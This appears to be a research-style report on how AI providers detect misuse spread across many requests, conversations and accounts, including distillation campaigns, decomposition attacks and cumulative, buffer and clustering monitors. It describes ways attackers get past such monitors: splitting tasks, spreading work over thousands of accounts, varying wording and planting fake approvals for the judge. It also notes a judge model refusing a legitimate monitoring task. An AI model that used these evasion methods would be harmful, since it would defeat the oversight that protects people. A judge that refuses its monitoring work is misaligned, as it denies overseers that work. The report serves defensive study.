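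Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the full reasoning of Google's Gemini model, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts covered a broad range of subjects, and Google inferred from this that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English across many kinds of task. A monitor that looked only for a narrow focus might have missed the campaign, but Google's systems recognised it in real time. Google attributes such attempts to private firms and researchers around the world but doesn't name them.

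OpenAI made its accusations the same day, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions, and knew that employees had written code to collect its models' answers. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences. Just Security, a law and policy journal, treats the memo as corroborating Anthropic's account. The memo does support the claim that DeepSeek was collecting answers on a large scale, but the passages these outlets quote concern who held the accounts and how they connected, so they add little evidence that repeated requests exposed the accounts.

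### Larger campaigns and less repetition

Lawfare reported that in April the White House released a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that better detection would make the abilities of distilled models harder to sustain, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

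By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The table compares its counts.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
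| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, and Anthropic gives no count for it. The February counts have no dates, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from the table. Some of the increase may also reflect better detection.

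Alibaba's campaign was obviously repetitive because its software added the same prompt to each request. Once someone had noticed the prompt, a provider could match it as a signature. At its peak the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

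Anthropic discovered that Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of about 56 per account, or fewer than six a day. The requests came from real customers with varied tasks, so neither the volume per account nor the similarity of the requests would reliably have distinguished this traffic from ordinary use.

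A provider has to rely more on evidence about the accounts themselves to find campaigns like this. Anthropic looks for technical details and irregular activity that tie accounts to services reselling access to its models. It then tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so it can act against them all at once. It may also ask the holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity. The dating-app network described earlier used such resellers too. Anthropic says it often shuts down accounts like these through its general checks for account abuse, which don't depend on recognising what the personas wrote.

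In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), similarly advised AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. They also urged model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records, because the campaigns spread their requests across several companies' services.

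### How far the evidence goes

The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI names six Chinese companies and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September.

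None of the three accused companies had responded publicly to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed covered them. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba became public in June. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors.

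China's government replied more fully after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July. The Ministry of Commerce said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). It also pointed to the very short gap between the release of leading US and Chinese models. That argument is weaker if, as Anthropic says, MiniMax began harvesting from a new model within a day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also rejected the September advisory and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use.

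Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several independent researchers also objected to the claims about K3, citing a lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

Their objection is strongest on how much distillation helped. A count of exchanges can show that someone collected answers in bulk, but not how much the resulting model improved. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which makes a large benefit plausible but doesn't establish how much any particular model gained. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it supports export controls on advanced chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. Its evidence that the traffic existed is better, because the counts are specific and Google and OpenAI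 independently reported similar activity on their own systems, although nobody outside the companies can audit the logs.

### Why repetition leaves a clearer trace than splitting

A distiller needs many answers to train a new model, and the answers have to exercise the abilities that model should learn, so the requests tend to have something in common. A click farm or a network of fake dating profiles also needs many requests, because each click or chat earns very little. In each case, the operator would gain less by sending fewer or more varied requests. A monitor can measure how similar the requests are without knowing what they are for.

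Someone who splits a task may need only a few answers. A detector like Chen and colleagues' could never flag a user who sent only the four ticket questions, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Lowering that number would not help much, since the questions have little in common. They are connected by how their answers fit together, which a distance between embeddings doesn't measure.

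Splitting a task into small requests leaves a repeated pattern when someone does it many times, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. A monitor with access to only one intrusion would have had to work out how the small technical jobs fitted together, but with access to all thirty or so, it could have detected the same sequence recurring.

### Honest traffic that looks the same

The 0.1% false positive rate in Chen and colleagues' experiment assumed a random stream of unrelated pictures, but real customers send less varied ones. A shop that uses an image classifier on stills from a security camera will submit thousands of nearly identical pictures of the same doorway, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that similarity-based defences may flag them as an attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) makes the same criticism of any method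 that compares queries one pair at a time, because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar.

With language models, much of this traffic comes from businesses that use templates. A retailer may run one prompt for product descriptions on every item it stocks, and an insurer may use another to sort claims. If a company starts these jobs at midnight on several accounts and pays for them all with one card, the provider sees high volume, a narrow focus, repeated structure, synchronised timing and shared payment. Anthropic named each of these as a sign of distillation. A start-up that has just switched providers may also use its full allowance on the first day, as the US agencies warn that distillers do.

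Evaluation suites, the sets of questions researchers use to measure a model's abilities, are even harder to tell apart from misuse. They contain hundreds or thousands of questions in a fixed format, usually about one ability, and researchers rerun them whenever a new model comes out. Some also cover dangerous subjects. When Brown and colleagues tried out thousands of hazardous questions on commercial models to build their benchmark, anyone monitoring the requests without knowing about the project would have seen what looked like someone collecting dangerous knowledge in bulk. Grading creates the same problem. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against written criteria, and many honest developers use models to score their own products in the same way.

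A provider can tell some of these cases apart by finding out who the customer is. A retailer has a contract, a website and products that match the descriptions. Researchers may have only a university address and an unpublished plan, and fraudsters know this. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened verification for all three. The legitimate customers who look most like distillers are therefore often the kind a distiller would pretend to be.

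NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied material is less useful. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it already has defences that can make a copied model perform worse. Subtly altered answers are harder to notice than a refusal, so a researcher wrongly suspected of distillation may not know to complain and may publish the worsened answers as a measurement of the model.

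## Tracking one conversation or account over time

The parts of a split task may not resemble each other, so a judge model has to read them together. They are easiest to find together in a single conversation, and next easiest in the history of a single account, which may contain hundreds of conversations. Researchers have built monitors for both, which differ mainly in how much earlier activity they show the judge model.

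### Judging a conversation as it grows

A cumulative judge rereads the conversation each time the user adds a message. If someone asks the four ticket questions in one chat, the judge checks the first question, then the first two together, then the first three, then all four, for signs of misuse. The provider doesn't have to store anything, because every request already contains the earlier conversation.

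*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests a cheap version of this judge. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. Some are jobs for AI agents, and the rest are questions or requests for images. Attacks using the split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The researchers gave a small model carefully written instructions and had it judge the user's messages cumulatively. It defended successfully 93% of the time, better than OpenAI's o3-mini or Llama Guard 4, a free safety classifier from Meta. It also cut costs by 90% and delay by half. The researchers call the problem "surprisingly easy" and report that the monitor stayed robust when they mixed in many random tasks and searched automatically for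 weaknesses.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, retested the idea on a newer model. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent jobs from DecomposedHarm. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, acted as the agent and made up the outputs of the agent's tools. Different monitors, also running on Gemma 4, then scored how suspicious each transcript was.

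They compared the monitors by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or on where a provider sets its threshold, so it doesn't measure how many honest users a particular threshold would flag.

The cumulative judge had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for a judge given only the agent's latest message. With the false positive rate held to 10%, the cumulative judge detected 96% of the harmful jobs and the one-message judge detected 78%.

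An AUC of 0.90 is surprisingly high for a monitor that can't see the history, if the harm appears only when someone combines the parts. One explanation is that the agent wrote each message with the whole conversation in view, so a single message can reveal what earlier steps were for. Another is that many of the jobs contain openly harmful steps. In one job, the agent sends a phishing email and collects the passwords that come back, long before it reaches the final goal of mailing them to the attacker. *THRD* (2026) reports a similar difference between two automated jailbreaks that work over several messages. Checking each message separately was enough to detect one, but handled the other's escalation badly.

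*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the sequential monitor on a harder dataset of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. To produce the harmful dialogues, an automated attacker chose each question based on the previous answers, and the researchers kept the dialogues in which it succeeded. The harmless dialogues use much of the same technical vocabulary for safe purposes. The monitor running on GPT-5.2 failed to stop 41% of the attacks in time and wrongly blocked 35% of the harmless dialogues. On a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, it wrongly blocked only 10% but missed 83% of the attacks.

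Detecting misuse is "surprisingly easy" on DecomposedHarm, but that is weak evidence that it would be easy when attackers adapt or when honest users discuss the same subjects as misusers.

### Stopping at the right answer

Shen and colleagues designed their monitor, TurnGate, to block a user early enough to prevent a dangerous task from being completed, but not so early that it stops a lot of students at their first question about chemistry. Once the last part of the task has arrived, blocking the user is too late to prevent anything.

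TurnGate reads the model's draft answer and the conversation so far before the user sees the draft, then passes or blocks it. It is meant to block the first answer that would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful aim. Suppose the model has already explained home printing, product photos and resale sites, and now drafts a detailed answer about the security features on concert tickets. TurnGate should block that draft because the user would then have enough information to make and sell fake tickets, but it should pass a draft that described the security features only vaguely. The user's questions are the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the questions can't distinguish them.

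The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on dialogues in which they had labelled the completing answer. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards and penalties. TurnGate received a reward for blocking the completing answer and a penalty for missing it or for blocking a harmless dialogue. It also received a penalty for blocking an attack too early, which was smaller the closer the block came to the completing answer. The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on dialogues held back from training.

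| Monitor | Reads draft answers | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at the right answer | Harmless dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| General judge (GPT-5.2) | Yes | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| Sequential monitor (GPT-5.2) | No | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| TurnGate | Yes | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 16.6% |

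Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to see the answers, and the ticket example shows why they are right in principle. But the general judge saw every answer and still missed far more attacks than the sequential monitor, which saw none. This may be partly because the general judge blocked less readily, but training seems to have mattered more. When the researchers trained the same small model on labels for whole dialogues, without marking the completing answer, it missed only 8.9% of attacks but blocked 62.9% of them early and stopped 39.1% of the harmless dialogues.

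That training doesn't transfer well. A version of TurnGate trained only on chemistry missed 12% of the chemistry attacks and 50% of the cybersecurity ones, so a provider would probably need labelled examples for each kind of harm. Persistence also helped the attacker. In a live test where it could change course after each block, it achieved 26% of its aims with one round of attempts and about two-thirds with five. The earlier blocks were good grounds for suspicion, but TurnGate judges each conversation separately and so didn't take them into account.

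TurnGate also has the problem of the novelist and the fraudster. If an honest user needs the complete set of answers, TurnGate is still meant to block the answer that completes it. The harmless dialogues in the test had different, safe aims, so the 16.6% figure doesn't measure how often TurnGate would block someone with an innocent reason to want exactly what a misuser wants.

### Early alarms and refused requests

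Pramod and colleagues examined the timing of alarms for agents, where the harm comes from what the agent does. For each harmful transcript, they marked a window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In the phishing example, at message 25 the agent decides to send the email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data. An alarm between those two messages counts as timely, while one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

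By this standard, the cumulative judge that caught 96% of the harmful jobs gave a timely first alarm in at most 17% of them. Almost all the mistimed alarms were early. Asking the judge to rate the agent's current action, instead of the intent behind the user's tasks, raised the timely share to 43% and barely reduced the number of jobs it caught.

The 17% figure understates the cumulative judge's performance. The judge often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step, and when the researchers allowed for this, it did about as well as the judge of actions. The window boundaries are also uncertain. A language model chose where each window opened, and when a different model repeated the exercise on 40 transcripts, the two picked exactly the same message in 67.5% of them.

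Whoever reviews an early alarm has to decide from what has happened so far, before anyone knows whether the user is a misuser. This can be a problem even when the user does turn out to be one. Pramod and colleagues read 21 early alarms and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, the conversation up to that point contained nothing harmful.

The researchers also tested the monitors on copies of the harmful transcripts, changed so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies, despite a false-alarm budget of 10%. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes, since the agent did nothing wrong and a block would have achieved nothing. For a monitor that follows an account, a refused request could still be worth recording, because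 the user may try again in another conversation.

### Writing down the facts first

Judge models perform worse as the record they read gets longer. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measured this with simulated bank transfers. An agent reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them, while a monitor looks for payments that break the rules. The test involves no malicious user, but a provider reading a long account history faces the same difficulty.

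The researchers padded the transcripts with irrelevant searches until some exceeded 50,000 tokens. The monitor scored each transcript for suspicion from 1 to 5. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the monitor, it gave noticeably higher scores to harmful transcripts than to harmless ones if they were short. The difference almost vanished in the longest transcripts, mostly because the monitor rated everything as suspicious. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors could even score harmless transcripts higher than harmful ones.

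Yang and colleagues' remedy uses two models. The first reads the whole transcript and lists the relevant facts in neutral language, without judging them. The second sees only this list, called a ledger, and scores the transcript. In one test case, which resembles a split task, an agent that is not allowed to transfer $9,500 makes three payments of $3,100 with harmless messages in between. The payments may be thousands of words apart in the transcript, but they are close together in the ledger. For most types of violation, the ledger restored a difference of more than 1.5 points between the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts of over 50,000 tokens.

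Neutral wording also helped avoid refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in at least 80% of cases when asked to judge the split payments directly, because it misclassified the task as a request to help launder money. It did list the payments when asked only for the facts. But neutral wording sometimes made the payments look routine, and the second model then gave them a low score.

Yang and colleagues also gave the first model a large hint about what sort of facts to collect, because they wrote separate instructions for each of the four violations they tested. A provider looking for misuse in general doesn't know in advance which details will matter.

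All seven Claude models in the study are now old. Pramod and colleagues tested a related method on Gemma 4, using one step to quote passages from the conversation and another to score the quotations. Separating these steps improved timing but not detection. The first alarm was timely in 50% of the harmful split jobs, the best result of any monitor they tested, while the AUC on the split jobs was 0.95, about the same as the cumulative judge's.

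### Choosing what to remember about an account

Rereading an account's entire history every time its owner sends a message would be slow and expensive, and the history may not fit in the judge model's context window. A provider therefore has to choose which requests to give the judge model.

The simplest choice is a rolling window, which keeps the most recent requests and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. This works well if the parts of a task come close together. Livelsberger asked his questions over about an hour, so even a short window would probably have held them all. A rolling window works badly for a task spread over months in a busy account.

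Brown and colleagues, who built the BSD benchmark of dangerous questions, proposed a buffer that keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones. A small classifier scores how suspicious each request is. The first thirty requests fill the buffer. After that, a new request enters only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring one, which it replaces. Each time the user sends a request, a judge model reads the buffer, sorted from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user looks harmful.

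Suppose an account has sent 400 requests, including the four ticket questions at long intervals, and its thirty highest-scoring requests all score at least 0.30. A window of the thirty most recent requests covers requests 371 to 400.

| Request | Question | Score | In the window | In the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40th | What security features tickets carry | 0.62 | No | Yes |
| 130th | How to print images at home | 0.35 | No | Yes |
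| 260th | How to photograph goods for a listing | 0.08 | No | No |
| 390th | Which marketplaces handle resale | 0.41 | Yes | Yes |

The window holds only one of the four ticket questions, which isn't enough to infer their purpose. Tripling the window to ninety requests would not add another ticket question. The buffer holds three of the four, including one from 360 requests ago, and a good judge might guess their purpose from those.

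The buffer can drop requests like the question about photographs, which scored low because it looks innocent. Parts of a split task are hard to catch for the same reason. The buffer also mixes the three ticket questions with 27 unrelated requests and loses the order in which they arrived. If the provider stores only the buffer, it can't recover a request dropped in March when a question in June makes it relevant.

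### How well the buffer works

Brown and colleagues first measured how much a detector can learn from one request. They tested whether Llama Guard 3 could distinguish parts of the BSD questions, which leading models refuse, from parts of questions on similar subjects that those models answer freely. Its AUC was 0.60, not much better than guessing. When they presented the dangerous questions as jailbreaks instead of in parts, its AUC was 0.71.

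The researchers then trained the classifier on a fifth of the prompts from each attack, an advantage a defender would rarely have in practice. The AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks but only to 0.76 for split questions. Even with this training, the classifier would score a harmless request above one from a split-question attack about a quarter of the time. The buffer uses the same classifier to choose what to keep.

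To test whole accounts, Brown and colleagues simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each. With the buffer, the AUC of Llama 3 70B rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while that of the trained Llama Guard, a much smaller model, rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A judge needs some ability to reason about how requests fit together to benefit much from a longer memory.

These models are from 2024, and today's judges would probably do better. The most comparable newer figure is 0.96, which Pramod and colleagues report for their cumulative judge. But they tested it on single conversations in which many of the parts looked suspicious on their own, so the figure doesn't measure progress on the same problem.

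The simulated accounts also differ from real ones in ways that could raise or lower the result. The harmless users all sent parts of questions about hazardous subjects, which makes them harder to clear than ordinary customers. But a simulated misuser with hundreds of requests must have drawn on many dangerous questions. A real misuser with one plan may send only a few relevant requests, giving the judge less evidence.

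Even with the buffer, harmless requests make misuse harder to detect. Every classifier that Brown and colleagues tested produced considerably more false positives when harmless requests made up more of a misuser's history. These requests make the signs of misuse fainter, so the defender has to lower its threshold to catch the same share of misusers, and it then flags more honest people.

Honest people who use a model heavily are also at a disadvantage, because their high-scoring requests accumulate. Suppose one in twenty of a microbiology student's requests gets a fairly high score. Her buffer contains about two of these after 40 requests and about twenty after 400. The judge receives the twenty together, without most of the lecture notes and essay drafts that would have explained them. A provider could correct for this by giving the judge a random sample of the student's other requests,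 or the total number she has sent.

### What AI companies disclose

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept the prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most business customers whose arrangements otherwise bar it from storing anything. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by noting that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one kind of jailbreak, for example, someone keeps rewording the same prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets past the safeguards.

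After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company therefore has everything from the past month but, from before that, mainly what looked suspicious at the time. If someone spread a task over several months and each part looked innocent, the early parts would be deleted before the last one was sent.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system the company planned to introduce from autumn 2026. Automated monitors analyse a rolling window of a business customer's traffic and compare activity across time and accounts. They look for attempts to develop hacking tools or biological weapons and for signs of a stolen employee login. Flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use its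 Fable models for internal purposes without the 30-day storage of their traffic, so it has no long history to search in those accounts. When it redeployed Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also listed retroactive analysis of misuse patterns among the model's defences, alongside classifiers that act during a conversation.

In the retention policy and the announcement of the new system, Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag, what share of misuse its monitors catch, or what share of honest customers they flag. So an outsider can't tell from these documents whether its monitors do better or worse than the ones researchers have tested on simulated users.

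OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own rules, and reports much stronger protections against harmful use of that ability. Before the release, OpenAI mentioned "monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity", which could mean following an account for weeks or watching a single session.

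### One misuser in one history

A cumulative judge depends on the misuser staying in one conversation, and a window or buffer depends on them staying in one account. The account should also belong to one person. If a company builds a homework app on a model and sends every pupil's questions through the same account, the thirty most suspicious requests may come from thirty different children, yet together they could look like one person's plan. OpenAI asks its API customers to attach an identifier to each user. A monitor could use these identifiers to keep a separate buffer for each child, but only if the customer supplies them.

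Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a misuser could switch accounts, but they argue that this takes effort, especially where a provider checks identities or payment details, and that a series of new accounts can look suspicious. These obstacles may be enough to deter a person acting alone, but they did not deter the distillers who reached Claude through thousands of accounts, who had far more money and more to gain.

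Tracking each account separately assumes that an attacker will send several pieces of a split attack from the same account. Brown and colleagues found in their 2026 hacking exercises that an ordinary monitor misses most split attacks when the pieces run in separate contexts. Keeping a buffer of each account's requests would have helped little if every account had sent only one or two of the pieces.

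## Finding related requests across accounts

When someone spreads a task over many accounts, the provider has to find the pieces among everyone else's requests before a judge model can read them together. The provider can sometimes link the accounts through payment details or timing, but people who expect this can avoid leaving such links. Anthropic describes services that resell access to Claude through what it calls "hydra clusters", large networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. Without evidence linking the accounts, a monitor can still look for requests that seem to belong together, whoever sent them.

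### Why a monitor can't compare everything

Related requests can be found by computing an embedding of every request on record and grouping similar ones. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude, groups past conversations in roughly this way. A study of past use can take hours, but a monitor meant to block requests must act before the user receives an answer. Brown and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper on distributed attacks that regrouping the whole record for each new request would be far too slow and expensive.

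Suppose the record holds a million transcripts and each embedding contains a thousand numbers. Comparing every transcript with every other takes about a million billion multiplications, and the monitor would have to repeat this for each new request. Comparing only the new request with each stored transcript takes a billion. If the transcripts are sorted into 5,000 groups, comparing the request with one summary per group takes five million. Brown and colleagues' monitor uses such summaries and updates them as requests arrive, a technique known as stream clustering.

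### From a request to a cluster

When a request arrives, an ordinary stateless monitor reads it with its context and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then computes an embedding, e, of the same text and compares it with the centre of each existing cluster. It measures similarity by the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results. If both lists have length 1, the dot product is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. With c(j) as the centre of cluster j and τ as a threshold, the assignment rule is:

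find the cluster j with the largest e · c(j)

if e · c(j) ≥ τ, add the request to cluster j

if e · c(j) < τ, open a new cluster with e as its centre

Each time a request joins a cluster, the system adjusts the cluster's centre to account for it. It also merges clusters that repeatedly match the same requests.

Each cluster has a buffer of suspicious contexts, with duplicates removed. The system calls a second judge model only if the new request looks very suspicious but not quite enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster contains enough evidence from different sessions. To meet the second condition, the cluster's k highest scores must add up to more than a set total, and at least k earlier contexts must each exceed a minimum score. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none would have triggered alone.

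The judge processes the new request alongside the most suspicious contexts in the cluster, then allows or refuses the request. Under its instructions, related offensive steps in different sessions count as strong evidence of organised misuse, and repetition within one session counts as weaker evidence.

For M clusters and embeddings of d numbers, the work for each request is roughly

cost = standard monitor + (d × M + M log M) + q × C

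The part in brackets is the time taken to compare the request with every centre and sort the results. C is the time taken to call the second judge, and q is 1 if the system calls it and 0 if it doesn't. Calling a language model is by far the slowest extra step, so the design depends on q being 0 for almost every request.

### Three accounts and one server

In this simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, τ is 0.8, and the system calls the judge when a cluster's three highest scores add up to more than 1.2. The standard monitor refuses only requests that score at least 0.9. One cluster of recipe questions already exists, with its centre at (0, 1). Three accounts then send requests about the same shipping company's server.

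| Account | Request | Embedding | Suspicion | Similarity to nearest centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | List the services the server runs | (1, 0) | 0.35 | 0 | Opens a cluster |
| B | Check whether a login works | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.45 | 0.96 | Joins A's cluster |
| C | Copy a folder of customer records | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.88 | Joins A's cluster |

After B's request, the centre of the new cluster moves to the average of the two embeddings, rescaled to length 1, which is about (0.99, 0.14). The similarity between C's request and that centre is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.14, or 0.88, while its similarity to the recipes is only 0.6. The cluster's three suspicion scores now add up to 1.30, so the judge reads all three requests together, although the standard monitor would have allowed each of them.

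If the judge decides that this is an intrusion, it can refuse C's request, but A and B already have their answers. The judge could also be wrong, because the three accounts may belong to the shipping company's own IT staff moving the records to a new machine. Nothing in the cluster shows whether they have permission. Similar requests are weak evidence that accounts are linked, because people working on the same thing may not be working together.

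### How much the clusters help

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on the split hacking exercises described earlier. They hid 50 such attacks among records of harmless coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless traffic. The standard and clustering monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, so the clustering monitor's advantage can't come from a stronger judge.

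| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The clustering monitor did better in every comparison. At the same false positive rate, it caught about eleven percentage points more campaigns than the standard monitor, but it still missed a third of them. The standard monitor did much better here than in the paper's first experiment, where it caught only about 20% of split attacks. One reason may be that a single refusal anywhere in a campaign counts as catching it.

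Brown and colleagues give the example of 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, about 400 harmless conversations would include a wrongful refusal, more than the number of harmful conversations. Misuse in real traffic is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

The clustering monitor also detected campaigns earlier. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the paper's measure of delay fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Part of this improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns, because the measure counts each missed campaign at its full length and the faster setting caught more of them (85.0% against 68.3%). Earlier refusal still matters in hacking, where the last steps usually do the most damage.

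The clustering added very little delay for about 99% of requests, while the rest had to wait for the second judge. These delays are relative to a standard monitor that already runs a language model on every request, so a provider without such a monitor would notice a larger difference.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. Their figures show the task getting harder. With ten harmless conversations per harmful one, the clustering monitor could catch 87.2% of campaigns while interrupting at most 3.09% of harmless conversations. With a hundred, it had to interrupt 4.30% to catch 85.0%. A large provider handles far more traffic than either test included, and the paper doesn't measure how much of the advantage would remain at that scale.

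The test also used an unusually strict policy that treated practice hacking exercises as forbidden, which let the researchers test the monitor on realistic tasks. The judge's instructions include a warning that this policy may block legitimate defensive work. In practice, a provider would want to allow many of these requests, which would make the harmful ones harder to distinguish.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

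Brown and colleagues also had six red-teamers, some of whom co-wrote the paper, spend two months testing successive versions of the monitor by attacking them. They produced more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. They could see each request's suspicion score and cluster, and could clear the monitor's memory and start again, which real attackers can't do.

The researchers found two main weaknesses in the monitor. When pieces of one attack used different vocabulary, they could land in neighbouring clusters, and neither cluster gathered enough evidence for a timely review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the buffers too long and caused false alarms. They changed the monitor to draw evidence from a set of related clusters, remove duplicates and show the judge only the most suspicious items.

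The researchers had designed the monitor for split attacks, but in the exercise it unexpectedly helped catch ordinary jailbreaks too, such as attempts to pass off an attack as code review. The red-teamers reused variants of the same jailbreak in new sessions and under new user IDs, so the judge could compare several versions. The more related activity in other sessions, the more often the monitor flagged a request. A longer history within the same conversation helped at first, but made little difference beyond a few thousand tokens.

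This is probably the most useful finding for a provider, because jailbreaks often take many attempts to develop. But it may overstate how well the monitor works, because the red-teamers were all working on a fixed set of exercises, which would make their requests more alike than those of unrelated attackers. Someone who already has a working jailbreak has less reason to send many variants, so the monitor would have fewer examples to compare.

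The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which red-teamers planted fake approvals to mislead the judge, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. But Brown and colleagues say the monitor doesn't solve distributed misuse. It works only if the pieces of an attack leave repeated evidence on related subjects, and an attacker who disguises the pieces well or has a strong jailbreak can still complete part of a task.

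### Why wording and purpose come apart

Clustering helped with the hacking exercises because the pieces of each attack still showed some sign of their purpose. The ticket questions may show much less, because ordinary embedding models group texts by meaning and these four questions are about quite different things. Liao and colleagues give a harmless parallel in which someone building a robot asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions serve one project but would normally belong to three different subjects.

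Similar requests can also come from unrelated people. A theatre manager and a fraudster might ask almost word for word how to recognise a genuine ticket, and an embedding model would correctly place their questions close together because they mean the same thing. A monitor that relies on this similarity can therefore group strangers' questions while failing to connect the parts of one person's plan in the same traffic.

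A question's purpose is rarely clear from that question alone, so a model has to learn from examples which questions tend to serve the same aim. Two research teams have trained embedding models to do this. Both started with aims that a language model had split into questions, then used contrastive learning, which trains a model to place chosen pairs of texts closer together and other pairs farther apart. The teams differ in which texts they pull together and in who or what makes the final decision.

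### TwinGate

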